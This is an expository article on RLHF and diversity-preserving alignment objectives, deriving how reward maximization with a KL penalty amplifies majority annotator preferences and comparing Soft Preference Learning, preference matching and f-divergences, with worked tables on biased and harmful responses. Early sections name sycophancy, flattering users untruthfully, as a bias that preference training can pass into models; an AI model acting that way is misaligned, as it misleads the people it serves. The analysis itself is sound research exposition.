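# Whether Diversity-Preserving Alignment Dilutes or Retains the Biases in Human Preference Data

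## Preference training, output diversity and the kinds of bias at stake

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers usually train it further on preference data, which record the response that human annotators preferred among two or more responses to the same prompt. This training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes responses like the preferred ones more probable, and in doing so passes on the annotators' tastes and mistakes. It also tends to narrow the range of responses that a model gives, and several research groups have proposed diversity-preserving objectives, which aim to keep probability on several acceptable responses instead of only the top-scoring one. One could predict either that these objectives dilute the biases in the data or that they retain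 them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives an example of two responses to a prompt asking how to improve one's sleep. One is a single sentence advising the user to keep a regular bedtime, avoid caffeine late in the day, and keep the bedroom quiet and dark. The other has headings, a numbered list for tonight, a list of daily habits, a rule of thumb, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose the long response, some because they can use the detail and others because they mistake length for quality. The long response then has a label share, the fraction of annotations that favor a response over its rival, of 60 percent. After training, a model might give the long response 60 percent of the time, nearly always, or less often than the annotators chose it.

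### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF has three steps in Lambert's account. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model that scores responses. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The starting model is the language model before preference training, and the policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

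*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an approach that later work followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, and trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

The usual reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. For responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

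P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. Solving for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), which is the log-odds that an annotator prefers A. The gap is 0 for an even split, 0.41 for the 60 percent in the sleep example, and 2.2 for 90 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

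A slim majority therefore enters training as a small gap, unless developers have already discarded the minority's annotations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent deployments keep only the majority's verdict on each pair and disregard the rest as noise. The reward model is then trained on a 60–40 split as if it were unanimous.

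The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single scale of quality on which annotators make random errors. When annotators hold conflicting values, fitting the model acts as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and unconstrained scores, the fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Borda scoring favors responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others reject. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the comparisons record neither the reason for a choice nor its strength. An annotator who chose a response because they needed its detail about sleep and one who chose it because its formatting impressed them produce identical data.

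In the last step the policy earns reward but pays for moving away from the starting model. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. A larger β means a stronger KL penalty, except in Halpern and colleagues' formulas, where β is the inverse and a larger value means a weaker penalty. Reward maximization is training toward the highest-scoring responses with at most the usual small KL penalty. It can turn small gaps in reward into large gaps in probability, because the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β), and β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

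Researchers disagree about how the penalty affects the variety of responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say it prevents mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few responses where many were possible. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) attribute the loss of variety to the penalty.

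Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which expresses the reward as beta times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the starting model's probabilities. The Bradley-Terry loss can then train the policy directly on the preference data. This targets the same optimum as the three-step pipeline, without a separate reward model.

Preference training is now one of several stages. Lambert describes 2026 training recipes that combine it with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In his account, the preference stage mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Language models also make many of the comparisons that people once made, which adds the judging model's tendencies to those of the annotators.

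### Variety of wording, of content and of viewpoint

Output diversity is how much a policy's responses vary when it answers the same prompt many times. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) summarizes evidence that alignment reduces this diversity more than it reduces variety across different prompts.

Responses can vary in wording, including sentence patterns, and in content, meaning what they tell the reader. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) measures variety of wording with scores such as Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total, and Self-BLEU, which rises as responses share more phrases. For content it uses the Vendi score, an estimate of how many effectively distinct responses a set contains. On Reddit conversations, base models, which have had no training beyond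 text prediction, gave more varied continuations than their instruction-tuned counterparts, in both wording and content. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds a similar drop in variety of content for stories that begin "Once upon a time", and the larger tuned models were mostly less varied than the smaller ones. Both comparisons cover post-training as a whole, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from preference training.

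*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) helps isolate the effect of preference training on output diversity. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. The score for variety of content was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0.21 after PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF) and 0.24 after DPO. The score for logical variety was 1.08 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 1.07 after PPO and 0.95 after DPO.

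In a comparison reviewed in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), Guo and colleagues found that instruction tuning tended to increase the variety of words but reduce the variety of sentence structure and meaning. This matters for bias because recent attempts to increase diversity in training mostly act on surface wording, according to *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025). Twenty long answers about sleep, each in different words, would score well on a measure of varied wording, although the preference for length would be as strong as before.

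Variety of viewpoint is the range of positions that responses take on questions where people disagree. Slocum and colleagues use the example of a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In their imagined survey, 55 percent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent education and job training, 15 percent a universal basic income and 10 percent lower taxes on the wealthy. A model can express this range by giving different answers at different times or by laying out several positions in a single answer. Lake and colleagues, also in Dhingra's review, found that alignment reduced the variety between responses but increased the number of perspectives within each one, a gain that a count of distinct answers would miss.

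### Where a bias comes from

Most annotators may share a bias. Lambert's examples are sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user even when that is untruthful), verbosity, formatting habits and prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the choice too much. He observes that faults like sycophancy often lie outside the criteria developers think to write down for annotators. Hiring more people from the same pool would not average out a shared bias. When two responses are otherwise equally good, a shared bias gives the response it favors more than half of the preference labels.

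Other preferences belong to a few annotators. In a team of 40 who contribute equally, one person's habits account for 2.5 percent of the data. The label share for such a preference is below one half, and the harder problem is deciding whether it is a bias at all, since errors and opinions look the same in comparison data. An annotator who approves a dangerous dose of a sleeping drug has made an error, but the 10 percent in the survey who favor lower taxes hold an opinion, and a developer who removes it has taken a side.

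Bias may also come from the starting model, which learned from text before annotators saw its responses. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and the model defaulted to a woman in a heterosexual relationship. He attributes such defaults to patterns in the training text that mode collapse then amplifies, but testing a finished assistant cannot separate the effects of that text from those of later training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites more direct evidence: RLHF models expressed better sentiment toward all groups tested, yet showed biases similar to those of the underlying models.

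The starting model influences the trained model in two ways. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model during training. In the standard setup, the starting model also generates the responses that annotators compare, so they cannot choose a kind of answer that it never produces.

### Two opposed expectations

Some researchers expect breadth to preserve bad responses that maximization would remove. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. On this view, narrowing is the purpose of preference training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe the intended effect of this training as making desirable behavior reliable and undesirable behavior rare. If 5 percent of annotators favored the dangerous dose over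 a safe one, a policy that gave each response a probability equal to its label share (preference matching) would recommend the dangerous dose in one answer out of twenty. A maximizing policy would almost never recommend it, unless the starting model strongly favored it.

The contrary expectation is that preserving diversity stops training from exaggerating the preferences of a slim majority. Dierking and colleagues also acknowledge that the pressure that makes bad behavior rare can turn a slight majority in pooled annotations into a strong preference. In the survey on inequality, a model that put 99 percent of its probability on the minimum wage would badly misrepresent a majority of 55 percent. If some annotators chose answers for their length or flattery rather than their merit, maximization turns a modest bias into a near certainty, while an objective that matched the policy's probabilities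 to the label shares would keep the bias at its original size.

Both expectations can be right, because a bias may be a minority or a majority preference. The dangerous dose is a minority response that does harm when it survives, while the taste for long answers is a majority preference that does harm when it grows. The misconception is evenly split in the population. If annotators split the same way, the true and false answers get equal scores, and maximization keeps their odds the same as in the starting model.

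How much output should vary also depends on the prompt. In Dhingra's example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the same response calls for uniformity on medical facts and safe doses but variety on treatments. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) add in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that varied output may reflect only uncertainty, with no human support for the different answers, and that concentrated output is appropriate where people strongly agree.

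### Diluted compared with what

A claim that an objective dilutes a bias needs a baseline. Suppose the starting model gives the long answer about sleep 30 percent of the time. If 60 percent of labels favor that answer and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy under reward maximization gives it about 96 percent of the time. Suppose a diversity-preserving objective instead produces a policy that gives it 60 percent of the time. This policy dilutes the preference for length relative to the maximizing policy, retains it exactly relative to the label share, and doubles the frequency of long answers relative to the starting model.

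Unless another baseline is named, training amplifies a bias if the probability of a biased response is above its label share, retains the bias if the two are equal, and dilutes it if the probability is below. This baseline separates the bias added by training from the bias already in the annotators' labels. A developer choosing between two objectives will care more about the comparison with the maximizing policy, while a comparison with the starting model measures the overall effect of preference training.

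A policy that matches the label share can still be biased. If 60 percent of annotators chose the long answer but only 45 percent would have chosen it on content alone, a policy that matches the 60 percent keeps all fifteen points that length added. The label share also describes the annotators the developer hired, who may differ from the model's users. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask anyone who claims to represent human variety to name the population they mean. They also show how an average can mislead, using a constructed example in which two groups of equal size prefer an option at rates of 80 and 20 percent. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall rate of 50 percent but is wrong about each group by 60 points.

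## How reward maximization enlarges a majority preference

When most annotators prefer a response, reward maximization usually gives it a larger share of the output than it had of the labels. A short derivation from the training objective shows how much larger.

### The optimal policy for two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The starting model gives A probability s, the label share of A is p, and the policy gives A probability a. Training maximizes

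a × r(A) + (1 − a) × r(B) − β × [a × ln(a/s) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − s))]

A small increase in a gains the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). It costs β times the distance between the policy's log-odds and the starting model's. At the optimum the gain equals the cost:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(s/(1 − s))]

Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), so

a/(1 − a) = s/(1 − s) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

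The policy's odds are therefore the starting model's odds times the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. Equivalently, Slocum and colleagues write that each response's probability under the policy is proportional to its probability under the starting model times p^(1/β), where p is that response's label share.

In their example, 80 percent of people prefer one response and 20 percent the other, so the annotators' odds are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 4 to the tenth power is about a million. If the starting model favors neither response, the policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999 percent of the time. The table applies the formula to other cases under the same assumption.

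| Label share of A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 100% |

The exponent magnifies bias in the labels along with the annotators' other preferences. For example, 60 percent of annotators chose the long answer about sleep, but only 45 percent would have chosen it on content alone. At a β of 0.1, a policy trained on the actual labels gives the long answer 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if the labels had reflected only content. The 15-point bias in the labels becomes an 86-point bias in the output because it turned a minority preference for the long answer into a majority one.

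The same rule holds for each pair of responses in a longer list. In the imagined survey on income inequality, the minimum wage leads education and job training by 55 to 20. At a β of 0.1, that ratio grows to about 25,000 to 1.

The starting model can offset the exponent, but only when the majority is slim. At a β of 0.1, a response with 60 percent of the labels ends above its label share unless the starting model gave it a probability below about 2.5 percent. For a response with 51 percent of the labels, that threshold is about 41 percent. If the starting model gave that response 30 percent, the optimal policy gives it 39 percent, which dilutes the majority's preference.

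When the majority is very slim, one of Slocum and colleagues' examples holds only at a low β. They say that the optimal policy will choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when people barely care which one a sentence uses. By their formula, a 51–49 split becomes only 60–40 at a β of 0.1. Reaching 98 percent takes a β near 0.01, the bottom of the usual range.

### Preference collapse

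Without a penalty, the size of the majority does not affect the optimal policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair of responses that splits annotators 51 to 49. An accurate reward model scores the first response only 0.04 higher. The average reward weights each score by the probability that the policy gives that response, so the policy that maximizes it always gives the first response.

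Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when minority preferences have almost no influence on the trained model. Earlier research often blamed this on the reward model, either because a single score cannot represent people who disagree or because the reward model overfits limited data. Xiao and colleagues show that collapse can occur even when the reward model reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly, so better data and a better reward model would not prevent it.

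A small β can cause collapse, and so can a starting model that strongly favors one option. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A and β is 1, so that the annotators' odds enter the formula unchanged. If the starting model favors B by 99 to 1, the optimal policy gives A only 1.5 percent of the time, so it collapses toward the option that the minority prefers.

Lopsided starting models seem to be common, at least when two particular texts are compared. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model often put nearly all of a pair's probability on one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time), so ten extra tokens, each with a probability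 of one half, make a text about a thousand times less likely.

Replacing the KL penalty with a different measure of distance does not remove the distortion. Xiao and colleagues consider f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between the policy's and the starting model's probabilities. The optimal policy still multiplies the starting model's probability by a quantity that grows with the reward, so it keeps the starting model's biases. With β at 1 and an even starting model, the KL penalty is the only f-divergence that reproduces the label shares exactly.

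The choice of divergence can still greatly change the amount of collapse. Forward KL, which swaps the policy and the starting model in the usual formula, is the best-known alternative. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives its optimum and proves that the combined probability of all responses other than the top one is at most β × (1 − the top response's starting probability) / (the smallest reward gap between the top response and any other). For the 80–20 split, with β at 0.1 and an even starting model, the optimum gives the majority's choice a probability of about 96.5 percent. That is well above its label share, but the minority's response would appear about once in 29 answers, compared with once in a million under the usual formula. Developers do not always want more variety. In the mathematics training reported in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the usual KL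 direction worked better, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than the task required.

### Whether the reward or the penalty causes the collapse

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, whereas several papers from 2026 blame the pursuit of average reward. To see what separates them, it helps to split the penalty in two. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity

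−KL(policy ‖ starting model) = entropy of the policy + average log-probability of its responses under the starting model

The entropy term rewards spreading probability over many responses. The other term rewards responses to which the starting model assigns high probability. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimal policy gives every response some probability. In the 80–20 example, however, that probability is one in a million, too small for any user to notice.

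Slocum and colleagues object that a single coefficient, β, controls both the entropy term and the term that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Raising β to get more variety therefore also pulls the policy closer to that model. Matching the label shares requires an entropy weight of 1, at least ten times the usual β. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own coefficient. Xiao and colleagues' preference-matching RLHF also relies on entropy.

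*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the penalty for a different reason, the direction of the divergence. The usual direction, reverse KL, heavily penalizes a policy for producing responses that its target makes improbable, but only lightly for missing one of several good responses. On this account, a policy trained with reverse KL settles on one peak of a target that has many. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target, and that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the target is already concentrated whichever direction is used. The 80–20 example supports them, because its target has only one peak and a policy that matched it perfectly would still have collapsed.

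The case against the reward term is older. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argued in 2022 that the standard reinforcement learning objective leads to a collapsed distribution. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the collapse as it develops during training. They assume that training climbs the average reward smoothly, with no penalty and no sampling noise. The log-odds of outcome i over outcome j then change at the rate

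p(i) × advantage(i) − p(j) × advantage(j)

where p is the policy's current probability for an outcome and the advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward. For two responses this simplifies to 2 × p(A) × p(B) × (r(A) − r(B)). The rate is positive whenever A scores higher, however small the gap, so A's odds keep rising and training never reaches a balance between the two. In the authors' view a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure, and developers must tune it carefully to avoid collapse.

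Sinha and colleagues go further and say that collapse is inevitable even among equally rewarded outcomes. Their equation does not support this, because if all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the odds don't change. In real training, sampling noise can shift the odds, and their experiments suggest that it or something like it matters. In a grid task with four equally rewarded peaks, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on a single peak, despite an entropy bonus.

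*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about ties. When a program marks each answer right or wrong, a policy that repeats one right answer gets the same reward as one that gives every right answer, so the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that favors variety. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the starting model's proportions.

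Separating the two distortions resolves much of the disagreement. The reward pushes the policy toward the majority's choice, and without the KL penalty the policy would always make that choice, even if only 51 percent of people preferred it. At its usual strength, the penalty is too weak to hold back this push. The penalty also pulls the policy toward whatever the starting model favored, and would keep it at the starting model if there were no reward. Slocum and colleagues are right that β cannot correct both distortions at once, but this makes the penalty a poor safeguard against majority amplification, not the cause of it.

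### Why trained models may miss the optimum

These results describe the best possible policy. As Xiao and colleagues state, they assume that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the global optimum. The figures above also assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the reward scores are true log-odds. If the reward model understated the gaps between responses, a small β would be less harmful, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that in practice β may partly correct such errors of scale.

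Developers often stop training well before the optimum. Xiao and colleagues understand from public information that OpenAI has done so. Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, the odds move about 35 times faster for an 80–20 split than for a 51–49 split from the same starting point, so stopping early may leave a slim majority nearly unchanged but still greatly enlarge a large one. Xiao and colleagues say early stopping can reduce the distortion but not eliminate it, because the training target is still distorted.

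A stronger penalty also slows the process. In mathematics training described in *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 delayed training collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts.

Dymetman shows that a model's limited capacity can worsen the collapse. His toy model writes sequences of three symbols, and a checker accepts the nine of the 27 possible sequences whose first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot vary the middle symbol and still ensure that the last matches the first. It can score well by repeating one symbol. At a β of 0.2, it put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one of them. The same model could have represented a policy almost twice as close to the ideal spread over all nine.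 However, a version trained to cover all nine produced acceptable sequences only 39 percent of the time.

Dymetman also tried a model that could represent the ideal spread of answers, but it collapsed too when the penalty β was small. Training moved quickly toward acceptable answers and got stuck on a few of them. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

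### How much diversity alignment removes

Real models do lose much of their variety, according to measurements, but much of the loss comes from training that precedes any preference data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, drew ten responses per prompt from two versions of Llama-3-8B and grouped those with equivalent meanings. The base model gave 8.13 distinct responses on average and the aligned version 2.58. A separate reward model scored the aligned version's responses much higher, 7.62 against 1.28.

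Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released every intermediate version. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

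| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained on step-by-step reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (trained on broader data) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, removed the most variety in both full pipelines. It removed more in the Think version, whose examples came from only two teacher models. DPO removed 23 points where more variety remained, but only 4 points in the Think version, where little was left. That small drop is therefore weak evidence that preference training is harmless.

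The reinforcement learning stage in the two full pipelines rewarded answers that a program could check. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it lowered the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's. The stage had no KL penalty that could have caused this loss, which favors the explanation that maximizing reward did. But the same stage slightly increased diversity in the Think version, so maximizing average reward does not reduce diversity in every model on every task within a normal training run.

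Other studies also found that the narrowing starts early, but they differ on how much later stages add. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that responses to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning alone. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured further narrowing at each later stage of OLMo 2's training, including DPO. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, in 100 different wordings. Base models favored different digits depending on the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all wordings produced the same distribution. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto that distribution's existing peaks, by a factor of about 1.43 in OLMo 2 and 1.28 in Tulu 3.

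These studies found a loss of variety, but they did not measure the label share of each response, which is needed to show amplification. Some of the lost responses were also wrong. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the drop in diversity remained, so the model had narrowed its range of good answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38 percent remained, so most of the lost variety there came from programs that did not work.

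## How diversity-preserving objectives change the output probabilities

Under standard training, the exponent 1/β turns a modest majority in the preference labels into near certainty in the model's output. Soft Preference Learning, proposed by Slocum and colleagues, lets developers set that exponent separately from the pull toward the starting model. Other methods drop the starting model from the objective, measure distance from it differently, or train the policy toward a target distribution built from the rewards.

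### Separate weights for variety and for the starting model

Soft Preference Learning splits the KL penalty into its two parts, gives entropy its own weight, α, and maximizes

average reward + α × (entropy of the policy) + β × (average log-probability of its responses under the starting model)

Take two responses, A and B. As before, s is the starting model's probability for A, p is A's label share, and a is the probability that the policy gives A. The objective becomes

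a × r(A) + (1 − a) × r(B) − α × [a × ln a + (1 − a) × ln(1 − a)] + β × [a × ln s + (1 − a) × ln(1 − s)]

For each unit of increase in a, the reward term changes by r(A) − r(B), the entropy term by −α × ln(a/(1 − a)), and the starting-model term by β × ln(s/(1 − s)). At the optimum these changes sum to zero:

α × ln(a/(1 − a)) = r(A) − r(B) + β × ln(s/(1 − s))

Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting it, dividing by α and taking exponentials gives

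a/(1 − a) = (s/(1 − s))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Equivalently, each response's probability is proportional to (starting probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α), where p is that response's label share. Setting α equal to β gives standard training. The derivation in Slocum and colleagues' appendix has some sign errors, but its final formula agrees with the one given here.

Raising α lowers the exponent on the annotators' odds, from 10 at an α of 0.1 to 2 at 0.5 and 1 at 1, and reduces the starting model's influence, because β/α shrinks. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, starting odds of 99 to 1 count as 1.6 to 1. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A but the starting model favors B by 99 to 1, the optimal policy at these settings gives A 49 percent of the time. Soft Preference Learning at an α of 1 therefore matches the label shares exactly only when the starting model favors neither response or β is zero.

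With more than two responses, p becomes the share of people who prefer a response to all the others, if one set of scores can describe everyone's choices. In the imagined survey on income inequality, the minimum wage has 55 percent support. If the starting model gives every response the same probability, the optimal policy recommends the minimum wage 99.996 percent of the time at an α of 0.1, 99 percent at 0.2, 81 percent at 0.5 and 55 percent at 1.

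The result resembles a change of temperature, the setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities as it generates text. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so small chances of a bad token accumulate over a long response. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole responses. Its optimal policy is the standard one raised to the power β/α and normalized. This keeps the responses in the same order of probability, so any response that a bias has made the most probable under standard training stays the most probable at every α.

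### Why the entropy weight cannot separate bias from quality

The table shows the formula's results for two prompts, each with two responses. One response to the first prompt is biased and has a label share of 60 percent, and one response to the second is harmful and has a label share of 10 percent. The starting model gives the two responses to each prompt equal probability, and β is 0.1.

| Entropy weight α | Biased response (60% of labels) | Harmful response (10% of labels) |
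|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard training) | 98.3% | about 3 in 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 0.0017% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 25% |

As α rises to 1, the probabilities of the biased and harmful responses move to their label shares. Compared with reward maximization, this dilutes the majority's bias but makes the minority's harmful choice far more common. Compared with the labels, it retains both. Only an α above 1 reduces the majority's bias below its label share, and it does this by pushing every split toward 50–50. At an α of 2, a response that nine in ten annotators rejected makes up a quarter of the output.

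The formula uses only the size of each reward gap, divided by α, and not the reason for the gap. In the sleep example, the preference for length raised the long answer's label share from 45 to 60 percent and its reward gap from −0.20 to 0.41. Raising α shrinks the contributions of length and content by the same factor. Under standard training, the preference for length makes the long answer 86 percentage points more likely. That increase falls to 62 points at an α of 0.2, 29 points at 0.5, and 15 points at 1, which matches the increase in label share. The long answer remains the more likely one at each of these values, although it would be the less likely one on content alone. If 60 percent of annotators had preferred a response because it was more accurate, its lead would have shrunk in the same way.

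In the table, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 removes about a quarter of the amplification of the biased response, while the harmful response still appears fewer than twice in 100,000 answers. An α of 0.5 removes about three quarters of the amplification, but the harmful response appears once in 82 answers. A small increase in α is therefore a possible compromise, though it works less well when annotators agree less about the harm. A harmful response that 30 percent of them favored would appear in 1.4 percent of answers at an α of 0.2 and in 16 percent at 0.5.

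### Preference matching without a pull toward the starting model

Xiao and colleagues started from the result they wanted, a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward). For two responses under the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities are the label shares. They then asked what function R of a response's probability π, added to its reward, would make this policy optimal whatever the rewards are. The answer must satisfy the differential equation

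π × R″(π) + 2 × R′(π) + 1/π = 0

In preference-matching RLHF, the solution for the regularizer is −ln π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −ln π over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy, so the method maximizes the average reward plus the entropy, with the entropy weighted at exactly 1. This is Soft Preference Learning with α at 1 and β at 0. The optimal policy reproduces the annotators' odds exactly, and the starting model does not affect it.

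This version failed on real text. After Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with it, the model's perplexity was 2,343.56, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and a low value usually indicates natural text. Llama-2-7B was damaged much less, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 after standard RLHF.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of possible responses, nearly all of which are meaningless. OPT-1.3B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,272. Suppose a meaningless text scores 10 points below a good response. With an entropy weight of 1 and no starting-model term, that text is about 22,000 times less probable than the good response, but a million such texts together are about 45 times as probable as the good response. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the same million texts would have negligible probability.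 The exponent that exaggerates slim majorities also makes nonsense improbable, so an objective that removes it needs some other safeguard. Another weakness of entropy as a training goal is that a model can raise it simply by writing longer responses, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) observes.

Xiao and colleagues' conditional variant uses the starting model to screen responses. Training applies only the entropy term to responses whose starting probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty, with a weight of 1, to those below it. At the optimum, responses above the threshold have probabilities proportional to exp(reward), and those below it have probabilities proportional to their starting probability times exp(reward). The starting model therefore helps to exclude implausible text but does not affect the proportions among plausible responses. The screen does not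 remove bias or harm, because a long-winded answer or one that recommends a dangerous dose can be fluent enough to pass the threshold, and it then keeps its odds against the other responses that pass.

### Other measures of distance

In standard RLHF, developers can also keep a single penalty and change how it measures distance from the starting model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to several f-divergences. For the divergences they cover, each defined by a function f, the optimal policy satisfies

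reward = β × f′(policy's probability / starting probability) + a constant

For the usual KL divergence, f′(u) is ln u + 1, which makes the policy's probability an exponential function of the reward. For forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u, and solving for the policy gives

policy's probability = starting probability × β / (c − reward)

Here c is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. If one response's reward is twice as far below c as another's, its probability relative to the starting model is half as large. Low-scoring responses therefore keep much more of their probability than they would under an exponential.

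The next table applies these formulas to the same two prompts, again with an even starting model and β = 0.1. The third row uses the divergence halfway between the usual KL and forward KL in a family that includes both.

| Penalty | Biased response (60% of labels) | Harmful response (10% of labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | 98.3% | about 3 in 10 billion |
| Jensen-Shannon | 99.4% | about 1 in 10 billion |
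| Halfway between usual and forward KL | 93.4% | 0.37% |
| Forward KL | 89.2% | 2.2% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, and Wang and colleagues list it among the alternatives that might balance reward and diversity. At this β, it amplifies the majority's preference slightly more than the usual penalty does, because it penalizes the same move away from the starting model less. Changing the divergence does not by itself make a policy more varied, and a fair comparison has to adjust β as well.

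Forward KL gives the biased response a probability of 89.2 percent, close to the 88.4 percent under Soft Preference Learning at an α of 0.2. But it makes the harmful response about 1,300 times more likely, at 2.2 percent against 0.0017 percent. In this example, Soft Preference Learning's entropy weight would better suit a developer who wants to moderate slim majorities and still suppress what nearly everyone rejects. Soft Preference Learning also gives the starting model's probabilities less weight as α rises, whereas every f-divergence in the table keeps them at full weight.

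Wang and colleagues found experimentally that choosing a divergence involved a tradeoff between reward and diversity. Slocum and colleagues compared their own method with seven settings between the usual KL and forward KL. They stopped at forward KL because responses beyond it were incoherent.

### Matching a target built from the rewards

Standard RLHF is a form of distribution matching, much like several recent methods that aim to match a distribution instead of maximizing reward. Dymetman shows that maximizing reward under a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the policy and a target proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β). The effect on a bias therefore depends on the shape of the target.

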